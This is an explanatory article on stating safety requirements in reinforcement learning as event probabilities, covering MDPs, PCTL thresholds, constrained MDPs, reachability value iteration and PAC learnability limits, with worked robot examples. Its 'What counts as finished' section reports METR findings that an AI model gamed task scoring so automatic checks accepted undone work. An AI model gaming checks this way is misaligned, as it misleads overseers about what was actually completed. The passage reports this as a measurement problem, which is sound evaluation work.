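# Specifying safety in reinforcement learning as the probability of events

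## Trajectories, events and their probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have trained agents to play games and control robots. An agent can collect a high reward and still have accidents along the way, so the subfield of safe reinforcement learning deals with requirements the agent must meet while it pursues reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the subfield's goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and in deployment.

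Many of these constraints are easiest to state as a limit on a probability. A hospital might accept an automated treatment plan only if the risk of death under it stays below a stated figure, and a warehouse might want its robot to finish the delivery in at least 99 runs out of 100. Both requirements set a limit on how often something may or must happen during a run. Defining them exactly requires a model of how the agent and its surroundings interact, and a definition of what counts as an event.

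### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state and, for each state-action pair, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution does not depend on how the process reached the current state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on whoever builds the model, who must include in the state everything about the past that affects the future.

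That chapter's example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a battery with two charge levels, high and low. The robot can search for cans, which drains the battery, or return to its base to recharge when the battery is low. (It can also stand still and wait for people to bring it cans, but this section omits that option.) The chapter writes the probabilities as letters, so the values used here are illustrative. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.7 and low with probability 0.3. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the battery dies, and somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. A search earns a reward of 2, or −3 if it ends in a rescue, and recharging earns nothing. A shift starts on a high battery and consists of three decisions.

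A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines it broadly, as a map from everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over the actions now available. A deterministic policy always assigns probability 1 to a single action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state.

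One complete run, the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through, is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy is the average of that sum over all the runs the policy might produce:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the average reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The main technical reason to discount is that some runs never end. A reward of 1 at every step of such a run has an infinite sum, but with $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted sum is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Runs that do end fit the same formula if the last step leads into an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which yields no further reward. A shift of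 three decisions needs no discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

Suppose that the robot always searches. The first search earns 2. At the second decision the battery is low with probability 0.3, and a search on a low battery earns $0.9\times 2-0.1\times 3=1.5$ on average, so this step adds $0.7\times 2+0.3\times 1.5=1.85$. By the third decision the chance of a low battery has risen to 0.48 and the search adds 1.76. The expected return is 5.61. The same arithmetic for two more cautious policies gives:

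| Policy | Expected return | Chance that the battery dies during the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always search | 5.61 | 7.8% |
| Recharge whenever the battery is low | 4.98 | 0% |
| Recharge when low, but search at the last decision regardless | 5.30 | 2.1% |

(The last policy needs a clock. Memoryless policies are enough for maximising expected return, as Goodall and colleagues remark, and that is true of this robot once the number of decisions left is part of the state.)

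Always searching has the highest expected return, even though the return already includes the penalty for a rescue. With a penalty of 10 instead of 3, the policy with the clock would have the highest expected return, and with a penalty above 18, recharging whenever the battery is low would. A designer can therefore make the robot more careful by raising the penalty. But the penalty only sets how much each dead battery reduces the return, and the designer learns only afterwards how many dead batteries result. Someone who cares about the values in the right-hand column may prefer to state the requirement directly in terms of them.

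### How a policy gives every event a probability

An event is a set of trajectories. For example, the event "the battery dies during the shift" is the set of all trajectories in which it does. An event happens on a given run if the run's trajectory is in the set. The event's probability under a given policy is the chance that following the policy produces such a trajectory.

The robot that always searches can drain its battery within three searches in three ways. It can drop to low at the first search and die at the second, with probability $0.3\times 0.1=0.03$. It can drop to low at the first, survive the second and die at the third, with probability $0.3\times 0.9\times 0.1=0.027$. Or it can stay high at the first, drop to low at the second and die at the third, with probability $0.7\times 0.3\times 0.1=0.021$. These probabilities sum to 0.078, the 7.8% in the table.

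All the factors in these products come from the environment, because the policy is deterministic. If the policy randomises, its own probabilities are factors too. In a small example from Goodall and colleagues, a path has probability $0.7\times 0.4\times 0.5=0.14$, where 0.7 and 0.5 come from the environment and 0.4 is the probability that the policy picks the action in between. Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, no choices remain, whether or not the policy randomises. The MDP becomes a Markov chain, which *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as a purely probabilistic system, and every event has one definite probability. Without a policy, the probability that this robot runs flat is undefined, because it depends on what the robot does on a low battery.

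A single infinite trajectory typically has probability zero, so the probability of an event over infinite runs generally cannot be found by summing the probabilities of its trajectories. The standard construction, which *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011) sets out for MDPs, starts from finite prefixes instead. It assigns to the set of all trajectories with a given prefix the product of the probabilities along that prefix. Exactly one probability measure agrees with all of these assignments, and it also covers events such as "the robot returns to its base infinitely often".

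An event probability is also an average. Write $\mathbf{1}_E$ for the variable that is 1 on a run where the event $E$ happens and 0 on a run where it does not. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{1}_E]=1\cdot\Pr\nolimits_\pi(E)+0\cdot\big(1-\Pr\nolimits_\pi(E)\big)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(E).$$

The probability of an event $E$ is the expected value of its indicator $\mathbf{1}_E$, which is 1 if the event occurs in a run and 0 otherwise. One can therefore estimate the probability by simulating many runs and averaging the indicator's values. Expected return is also an average over runs of a number computed from each run, and reinforcement learning has many methods for averages of this form. However, a return sums numbers that arrive step by step, while $\mathbf{1}_E$ is a single value assigned to the complete run, and for some events no reward on the original states sums to that value.

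### Labels, and the events one can build from them

Modellers attach labels to states, such as "goal", "unsafe" or "place A", and describe an event by the labels that a run passes through rather than by listing every trajectory in the event. A label is technically called an atomic proposition, which is a statement that is true or false in each state. In the miniature Pac-Man game that Goodall and colleagues use as their running example, the goal is to collect the food and the safety requirement is to avoid the ghost. Two labels are enough, one for the states in which Pac-Man has reached the food and another for those in which the ghost has caught him.

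Labelling states can reveal that a model is missing one. The textbook's soda-can robot has no state for a dead battery, because a rescued robot starts the next step with a high charge. The dead battery appears only as a penalty in the rewards. Adding a third state, "rescued", which works exactly as "high" does but carries the label "flat", fixes this. None of the figures in the table change, and the event is now "the run enters a state with the label flat".

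Most safety requirements on a single run have one of a few shapes:

- Reach: the run enters a goal state at some point.
- Avoid: the run never enters an unsafe state.
- Reach before danger: the run enters the goal, and enters no unsafe state before that.
- Visit in order: the run goes to place A and afterwards to place B.
- Repeat forever: the run keeps coming back to place A, without end.

Reaching a set of states and avoiding it are complementary events. If the robot enters a "flat" state with probability 0.078, it avoids all such states with probability 0.922. An upper bound of p on the probability of reaching the set therefore implies a lower bound of 1 − p on the probability of avoiding it.

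### Writing the requirement as a threshold

A requirement adds a number to an event. The most common notation for this is that of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which comes from the verification of computer systems in the 1990s. Computer scientists there wanted to check mathematically whether a design meets its specification, and for many designs the honest specification contains a probability, because components fail, networks lose messages and some protocols toss coins on purpose. The standard example is a service with a deadline: after a request, the system should deliver the service within two seconds, with probability at least 98%. If one step of the model lasts one second, PCTL expresses the deadline part as

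$$P_{\ge 0.98}\,[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le 2}\ \text{served}\,]$$

The letter F means "at some point in the future", and the superscript limits that future to two steps. $P_{\ge 0.98}$ turns the event into a claim that is true in a given state if the runs from that state in which the event happens have a total probability of at least 0.98, and false otherwise. Two other operators express the remaining simple shapes. G means "at every point from now on", so $P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathrm{G}\ \neg\text{unsafe}]$ is a requirement to avoid danger ($\neg$ means "not"). U means "until", so $P_{\ge 0.9}[\neg\text{unsafe}\ \mathrm{U}\ \text{goal}]$ is a requirement to reach the goal before any danger. PCTL requires a probability operator around each temporal operator, so it can't directly express visiting in order or repeating forever, and people generally use a related language, linear temporal logic, for those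 shapes.

The words "after a request" take a second layer:

$$P_{\ge 1}\,[\,\mathrm{G}\,(\text{request}\Rightarrow P_{\ge 0.98}[\mathrm{F}^{\le 2}\ \text{served}])\,]$$

Suppose a specification requires that, with probability 1, whenever the system is in a state with a request, the chance of timely service from that state is at least 98%. This requirement applies to each request separately, so it is much weaker than requiring a 98% chance that a whole day passes without a late delivery. If a hundred requests arrive in a day, and each independently has a 98% chance of timely service, the probability that all are served in time is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide which requirement they mean, and the English wording is often ambiguous.

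PCTL formulas are claims about Markov chains, which include no choice of actions. To apply a formula to an agent, we therefore fix the agent's policy and check the resulting chain. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calls a policy feasible for a formula if the formula is true in the initial state of that chain. For the soda-can robot, the requirement $P_{\le 0.05}[\mathrm{F}^{\le 3}\ \text{flat}]$ allows at most a 5% chance of a dead battery within three steps. Always searching is infeasible because it has a 7.8% chance of draining the battery in that time, while the other two policies in the table are feasible.

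### Constrained MDPs

Much of safe reinforcement learning states its requirements differently, with a constrained MDP. This is an MDP with a second signal next to the reward, the cost, and a limit on it. Goodall and colleagues call constraints of this sort the most popular way of modelling the problem, and give the task as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

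where $C$ is the cost, $\gamma_c$ is its own discount factor and $d$ is the limit. There can be several costs, each with a limit. A cost may stand for something that accumulates, such as energy or wear, or it may simply flag danger: in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) each state has a cost of either 0 or 1.

Suppose the soda-can robot incurs a cost of 1 for every dead battery, with no discounting and a limit of 0.05 on the expected cost. Of the three policies in the table, the one with the clock now has the highest return among those within the limit, but its expected cost is only 0.021. The robot can get a higher return by tossing a coin when the battery is low at the second decision, searching on heads and recharging on tails, and still searching at the last decision. This raises the expected cost to 0.0495 and the expected return to 5.45. Kushwaha and colleagues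 credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with the proof that a finite constrained MDP has an optimal policy that may need to randomise in this way. They connect the need to randomise with having several constraints, but a single constraint is enough in the robot's case.

A constrained MDP limits an average cost, which is only sometimes the probability of an event. In a shift of three decisions the battery can die at most once, so the cost of a run is 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of a dead battery. In longer shifts the battery can die more than once, and the two can differ. Suppose one robot's battery dies once in each of 10 shifts out of every 100, while another's dies ten times in a single shift out of every 100. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per shift, so a constrained MDP cannot distinguish them, but the probability that the battery dies at least once in a shift is 10% for the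 first and 1% for the second. Discounting also makes the average cost differ from the probability. With $\gamma_c=0.9$, always searching for three decisions has an expected cost of about 0.066 if a dead battery counts at the decision that caused it, but the battery dies in 7.8% of shifts. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a careful choice of cost can make an average-cost limit strong enough to guarantee a probability limit, but even then the two formulations are not equivalent.

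A chance constraint limits the probability of an event directly. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) keeps the costs and gives each one a budget for the run and an allowed probability of exceeding it. Whether a run is over budget depends on everything that happened in it, so the policies may use a summary of the run so far as well as the current state.

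Papers on constrained MDPs also contain probabilities that are easy to misread as event probabilities. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy selected during learning keeps its expected cost under the limit. That probability is over the randomness of the learning process. The limit applies only to the average cost, and the paper states explicitly that the cost of an individual run may exceed it.

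## The probability of finishing a task

Often people mainly want an agent to finish its task, such as a robot delivering a parcel or the soda-can robot getting back to its base. The goal states are those in which the task is complete, and a policy's reachability probability is the probability that a run under that policy ever enters one. The event has no deadline, so a run that reaches a goal state after a million steps counts as much as one that reaches it after two.

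Many harder event probabilities can be reduced to the probability of finishing a task. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that finding the best policy for any requirement in linear temporal logic reduces to a reachability problem on a suitably enlarged MDP.

### A recursive equation

Write $V(s)$ for the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can achieve from state $s$. In a goal state $V$ is 1, and in a state from which no policy can reach the goal it is 0. In every other state the agent takes an action, lands somewhere, and continues from there as well as it can:

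$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For the reachability probability of a given policy, the policy's action replaces the maximum.

If the transition probabilities are known, value iteration, which dates to Richard Bellman in 1957, can solve these equations. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the version for reachability. This version starts with 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else, computes the right-hand side for every state, puts the results back in, and repeats. After n rounds, the number in each state is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps, and these numbers rise towards $V$ as n grows.

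A delivery robot is in front of a sticky door. Pushing the door gets the robot to the customer with probability 0.6, leaves it where it was with probability 0.3, and breaks the robot with probability 0.1. The robot can also take an old lift, which delivers it with probability 0.8 and otherwise traps it permanently. The highest probability of delivery, $x$, satisfies $x=\max(0.6+0.3x,\ 0.8)$. Value iteration gives 0.8 in the first round, then 0.84, then 0.852, and approaches 6/7, or about 0.857. The lift is the better choice with one step left, but with many steps left the robot should keep pushing the door as long as it sticks.

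Value iteration that starts from 0 always underestimates the probability, and it can be hard to know by how much. Suppose there is no lift, and each push opens the door with probability 0.001, breaks the robot with probability 0.001, and otherwise changes nothing. By symmetry, the robot eventually opens the door with probability 0.5. Value iteration produces 0.001 and then 0.001998, so a programmer who stops once the values change by less than 0.001 per round will report about 0.002.

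The usual remedy is interval iteration, which runs a second iteration downwards from 1 to get upper bounds. For this door, the gap between the two bounds after n rounds is $0.998^n$. The programmer can see when the gap falls below 0.01, which takes about 2,300 rounds.

### Why the least solution is the right one

Upper bounds found in this way do not always come down. Imagine a state in which the robot can either wait where it is or try to finish, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks it. Waiting leads back to the same state, so the equation is

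$$x=\max(x,\ 0.9)$$

and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. The true value is 0.9, because waiting never completes the task and the robot can do no better than to try at some point. The larger solutions are circular: if the state had value 1, waiting in it would have value 1 as well, and that would justify the value 1. Iteration from 0 gives 0.9 in the first round and stays there, while iteration from 1 stays at 1.

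The true reachability probabilities are the least solution of the equations. If value iteration starts from 0 outside the goal, its starting values are no larger than any solution $y$. Each round preserves this ordering and leaves $y$ unchanged, so the values never exceed $y$. They converge to the true probabilities $V$, so $V$ cannot exceed $y$ either.

The least solution is also correct when the agent minimises a reachability probability, as it should when the labelled states are dangerous. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) uses this fact for both minimum and maximum probabilities. If trying carried a 0.9 chance of an accident, the equation would be $x=\min(x,\ 0.9)$, and every number from 0 to 0.9 would solve it. The least solution, 0, is correct because a robot that waits forever never has the accident.

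The extra solutions come from end components. An end component is a set of states together with some of the actions available in them. An agent that takes only those actions never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. The state with the "wait" action is an end component on its own, and larger end components also produce extra solutions. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives an example in which two states lead to each other, and each keeps its upper bound of 1 because the other has an upper bound of 1. In a small MDP that Palasamudram and colleagues use, the lower bound for the starting state never rises above 0.5 and the upper bound never falls below 1, however many iterations are run.

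If there are no end components outside the terminal states, the solution is unique. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) explains that value iteration then converges to it from any starting values between 0 and 1. It also notes that one can check for end components in polynomial time and describes how to remove them. Within an end component, the agent can reach whichever state has the best exit, so all the states have the same value. One can therefore merge them into a single state whose only actions are the exits, or into a failure state if there are no exits. For the waiting robot, this removes "wait" and leaves the equation $x=0.9$.

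A learning agent meets the same problem in a less visible form. Q-learning, one of the standard methods of reinforcement learning, needs no transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state-action pair and, after each step, moves the estimate part of the way towards the best estimate in the state $s'$ where the agent landed:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

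Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the update has no discount factor. Programmers often start all the estimates high so that the agent tries every action before it settles on one. But if both of the waiting robot's estimates start at 1, the estimate for trying falls towards 0.9, while the estimate for waiting stays at 1 because its update target is also 1. The robot ends up waiting forever, so its probability of finishing is 0.

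Starting from 0 does not fully solve this. The update can never lower the estimate for waiting, because the maximum on the right already includes that estimate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 on the first visit to each pair, which is a common choice, and the first attempt succeeds. The estimate for trying is then 1. If the robot waits once before it has seen a failure, the estimate for waiting also becomes 1 and stays there. Even with exact values, waiting and trying tie at 0.9, and a robot that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never finishes.

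### Discounting can reverse the order of two routes

Discounting removes these difficulties. If a success at step $k$ counts as $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ below 1, each step of waiting reduces the value of success. The waiting robot's equation becomes $x=\max(\gamma x,\ 0.9\gamma)$, whose only solution is $0.9\gamma$. This is one reason many people train an agent to reach a goal by giving it a reward of 1 on arrival and discounting as usual.

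The agent then maximises a different quantity, though. Its score is the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which the run arrives, and runs that never arrive count as 0. Speed enters the score as well as success. Suppose route A reaches the goal with probability 0.9 after 50 steps, and route B with probability 0.7 after 2 steps:

| Discount factor | Score of route A | Score of route B |
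|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent learns to take the route that fails three times as often. Route A has the higher expected discounted return only if $\gamma^{48}$ exceeds 7/9, which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.9948. If route A took 500 steps, $\gamma$ would have to be above about 0.9995. The threshold depends on the lengths and success rates of the routes, which the agent is supposed to learn. Choosing a factor very close to 1 tends to slow learning, and no fixed factor is close enough for every environment.

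*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a certain small set of states and actions, no single discounted reward gives the right policy for reaching a goal under all possible transition probabilities. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run.

It uses an environment with one real decision. At first, action 1 certainly leads to the goal, and action 2 certainly leads to a side state that the agent can never leave. Any reward that works must give action 1 a higher score, by some definite margin. The probabilities are then changed slightly, so that action 1 occasionally fails and the side state has a tiny chance at each step of releasing the agent into the goal. Action 2 now eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the better choice. But the release comes so late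 that discounting makes the reward almost worthless, and if the changes are small enough, action 1 still has the higher score. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success rate of 0.95 for action 1 and a release probability of 0.001 per step, the ordinary reward on arrival gives action 1 a score of about 0.94 and action 2 about 0.09.

Replacing the discounted sum with a long-run average preserves the best policy. Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 at every step from the arrival at the goal onwards, so the average over an endless run tends to 1 if the run reaches the goal and is 0 if it doesn't. The expected average is then exactly the probability of reaching the goal. However, algorithms for average rewards have weaker guarantees than algorithms for discounted rewards because of the objective itself.

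### No sample bound covers every environment

For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable failure rate δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Before running the algorithm, the user can bound the number of samples it needs using ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The bound has to hold for every MDP of that size, because the learner does not know which one it is in.

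Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a requirement in linear temporal logic allows this if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always suffices to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" and "stay out of danger for 100 steps" are finitary. "Reach the goal eventually" is not, because a run that has not reached the goal may still do so. "Never enter danger" is not finitary either, because a run that has been safe so far may still enter danger later.

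Their proof compares two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, while the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The environments differ only in which action is which. An agent that keeps choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, however small $p$ is, and an agent that keeps choosing the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen itself leave the starting state, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. With probability $(1-p)^N$, it sees nothing of the kind in $N$ samples, and then any policy it returns is a poor one in at least one of the environments. From this Yang and colleagues derive

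$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

for δ below one half. With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent needs at least about 1,600 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be as small as one likes, no finite number is enough for every environment. The bound applies even to a learner that may sample any action in any state it chooses, without having to walk there first.

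A deadline makes rare transitions unimportant. If $p$ is one in a million and the agent has 100 steps, even the right action succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001. A wrong guess therefore lowers the probability of success by no more than about 0.0001, which is well within any tolerance a user is likely to choose. Without the deadline, the same wrong guess lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0.

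Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every requirement that is not finitary by relabeling the states. Each such requirement has an endless run that satisfies it although at every moment some continuation would violate it, or one that violates it although at every moment some continuation would satisfy it. They label the states so that looping in the starting state follows this run and one of the two exits switches to the violating (or satisfying) continuation. Satisfying the requirement is then equivalent to reaching the goal in the original pair of environments, so the same bound applies.

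Alur and colleagues, working at the same time, proved that no PAC algorithm exists for requirements to stay safe forever, and state that the result also holds for reaching a goal. They trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. A requirement is robust if the best policy for a slightly inaccurate model is still nearly the best in reality, and discounted rewards have this property. A robot whose chance of success at each step is exactly 0 will never succeed, while one whose chance is one in a million will eventually succeed with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, their scores differ by only about 0.0001. A learner can only estimate transition probabilities approximately, so it cannot tell these robots apart after any fixed number of steps.

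Yang and colleagues also checked whether existing algorithms behave as the theorem implies. They ran several published methods in the two-action environment, varying $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each method returned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For every value of $p$, the success rate eventually rose towards 1, but the number of samples needed to reach 90% grew steeply as $p$ fell. Someone who does not know $p$ therefore cannot tell from the number of samples alone whether the agent has finished learning.

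The theorem rules out a guarantee, made in advance and valid for every environment, about when the learning will be good enough. Agents can still learn to reach goals, as they did in these experiments. For a task with a real deadline, the simplest response is to put the deadline into the requirement. For tasks without one, researchers have kept the requirement and either weakened the guarantee or added an assumption.

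### Guarantees that remain possible

PAC guarantees become possible again if the user knows the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment, because the agent can then infer from enough failed attempts that a transition is probably impossible. Suppose that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. An action that could lead to the goal would fail to do so 6,900 times in a row with a probability of at most about 0.1%, so after that many failures the agent can be fairly sure that the action doesn't lead there. However, nobody can supply this minimum probability for a truly unknown environment.

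In a May 2026 paper, Palasamudram and colleagues present an algorithm that guesses the smallest transition probability in stages. In stage $k$, it uses $2^{-k}$ as the guess, the tolerance, and the failure rate. It samples the environment often enough for these settings, builds a partial model with cautious estimates of the transition probabilities, merges end components, and computes upper and lower bounds by interval iteration. It then outputs the best policy in the model and moves on to the next stage.

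At some stage the guess drops below the true smallest probability, and every stage from then on has a valid PAC guarantee. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a positive gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, any nearly optimal policy among them is exactly optimal. If the smallest probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.01, both conditions hold from stage 10 onwards, and the failure rates of those stages add up to less than 0.2%. The failure rates have a finite sum in every environment, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm outputs only optimal policies.

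This result assumes a finite MDP with known states and actions and a simulator that the agent can reset, but it requires no numerical knowledge of the environment. The drawback is that the user never learns which stage was decisive. Palasamudram and colleagues credit Le and colleagues (2024) with the first convergence result of this kind, which used long-run average rewards and a sequence of discount factors approaching 1. They argue that their own method shows more directly how convergence depends on the environment.

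*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, October 2026) presents Quasar, an algorithm that needs no model. (MEC stands for maximal end component, an end component that no larger one contains.) Quasar is the undiscounted Q-learning described above, with the estimates for goal states fixed at 1 and all others starting at 0. Chang and Bansal prove that it converges to the true reachability probabilities if there are no end components outside the terminal states.

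The usual proof for Q-learning relies on the discount factor, which shrinks the errors in every round. Chang and Bansal use the time until a run ends instead. Let $T_s$ be the longest expected time, over all policies, that a run from state $s$ takes to reach a terminal state. Without end components this time is finite, since no policy can keep the run going forever. If one divides the error in each state by $T_s$, a round of value iteration shrinks the largest of these weighted errors at least by the factor

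$$\beta=1-\frac{1}{\max_s T_s}$$

The robot at the sticky door stays there longest if it always pushes, which takes 1/0.7 steps on average. This gives β = 0.3, and the errors of the values 0.8, 0.84 and 0.852 shrink by a factor of 0.3 in each round. An environment in which runs can last 100 steps on average has β = 0.99, which acts like a built-in discount factor. If the robot could wait forever, $T_s$ would be infinite and the proof would fail, consistent with the example of the waiting robot.

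The theorem also requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It applies to the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate. An agent that continues to explore at random will do worse than this policy.

Chang and Bansal describe the condition on end components as a building block, since merging end components turns any MDP into one that satisfies it. But merging them requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner in an unknown environment does not know this at the start. Three of the nine benchmark models in their experiments contained end components, which they merged before training. They name the general case as the most pressing next step.

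In the experiments, a version of Quasar that replays each run backwards needed far fewer samples than the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues. Within 36 hours, the staged algorithm brought its error below 0.01 and kept it there on two of the nine models. On one of these two it used 28 million samples, where Quasar used 5. The comparison somewhat overstates Quasar's advantage, because in six of the nine models the best reachability probability is exactly 1, and the first backward replay of a successful run sets every estimate along the path to 1. Quasar needed about ten thousand samples where the true value was 0.55 and about ten million where it was 0.5. In another model the true value is about 0.00002 and so is Quasar's final error, as it would be if the estimate had never moved from 0. This result counts as a success because the threshold was 0.01, but an error of that size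 could matter a great deal for a safety requirement about rare events.

Another approach keeps the PAC guarantee but changes the policies that the agent's policy is compared with. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, introduce the expected conditional distance of a policy, which is the average number of steps until a run reaches the goal, counting runs that never reach it as 0. Route A has an expected conditional distance of 0.9 × 50 = 45, and route B has 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The user sets a limit ℓ, and the algorithm returns a policy that is, with high probability, within ε of the best policy whose expected conditional distance is at most ℓ.

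With a limit of 45 or more, the agent has to do nearly as well as route A. With a limit of 10, it only has to match the best policy within that limit. That policy takes route A about one time in five and succeeds with probability 0.74. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the environment, but a user who sets the limit too low gets a valid guarantee that compares the agent with the wrong policy.

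The limit helps because the agent can give up on long runs. If the average distance is at most ℓ, the probability that a run reaches the goal only after more than 4ℓ/ε steps is at most ε/4. For ℓ = 45 and ε = 0.1, the agent can stop every run after 1,800 steps and lose at most 0.025 in success probability. The algorithm therefore has a deadline again, but now derives it from the user's limit. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) applies the same idea to games in which an opponent tries to keep the agent from its goal. Its algorithm stops runs after 2(ℓ + 1)/ε steps and loses at most ε/2 in success probability.

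Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow with the distance. If the only decision that matters lies at the end of a long path, the agent cannot learn anything about that decision until it reaches it. The distance can be large even in a small environment. In a chain of 11 states where each step moves forward with probability one half and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, it is at least 1,024. Their algorithm is efficient in the theoretical sense that its sample bound is polynomial, but the bound includes the sixth power of the number of states, the sixth power of 1/ε and the third power of ℓ. For 10 states, 2 actions, ℓ = 45 and ε = 0.1, it comes to more than $10^{17}$ samples before constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be much lower, but the paper contains no experiments to test that.

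Engineers often already have a controller that usually reaches the goal, though not very efficiently, which none of these papers assumes. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) builds on such a controller. If the controller reaches the goal from every starting state with probability at least 1 − η, the agent does so too while it learns to collect more reward. The agent estimates how good each state is, and normally chooses its own action only if it can update this estimate so that the current state scores higher, by a fixed margin, than the last state that passed the same test. Otherwise the old controller acts. Early in a run, the agent may also act without passing the test, with a probability that shrinks at every step. The strength of the guarantee depends on how reliably the controller reaches the goal, and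 someone has to establish η first, for example by running the controller many times.

### What counts as finished

All of these results take the set of goal states as given. When people measure current AI agents, the choice of that set can matter more than any later step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent has a probability of one half of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This probability averages over different tasks of similar length as well as over repeated runs, so it is not the reachability probability of any single task.

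The 50% threshold is a choice, and the time horizon depends heavily on it. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Someone who needs an agent to finish four times out of five can therefore expect that only on tasks about a tenth as long as the 50% time horizon.

The definition of success can matter even more. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how one scores cheating. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest. When a model games the scoring, an automatic check may accept the run as complete although nobody would call the task done. Counting such runs as successes rather than failures raises the completion probability at every task length where they occur.

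## The probability of going bankrupt

Bankruptcy, like finishing a task, means reaching certain states, here those where the money has run out. But the agent should make bankruptcy unlikely, and this brings two complications. Whether a run ends in bankruptcy depends on an amount of money that rises and falls throughout the run, and an agent can often avoid bankruptcy by doing nothing.

### The gambler's problem

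The usual example comes from *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. A gambler bets on coin flips until he has 100 dollars or nothing. Before each flip he stakes a whole number of dollars, no more than he has and no more than he still needs to reach 100. If the coin lands heads, he wins the amount he staked, and if it lands tails, he loses it. The state is his capital. The flip that takes him to 100 dollars earns a reward of 1, every other flip earns 0, and there is no discounting.

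A run therefore has a return of 1 if it reaches 100 and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the probability of reaching 100 from it. If the gambler stakes at least a dollar on every flip, the game ends with probability 1, and his probability of ruin from a state is 1 minus the state's value.

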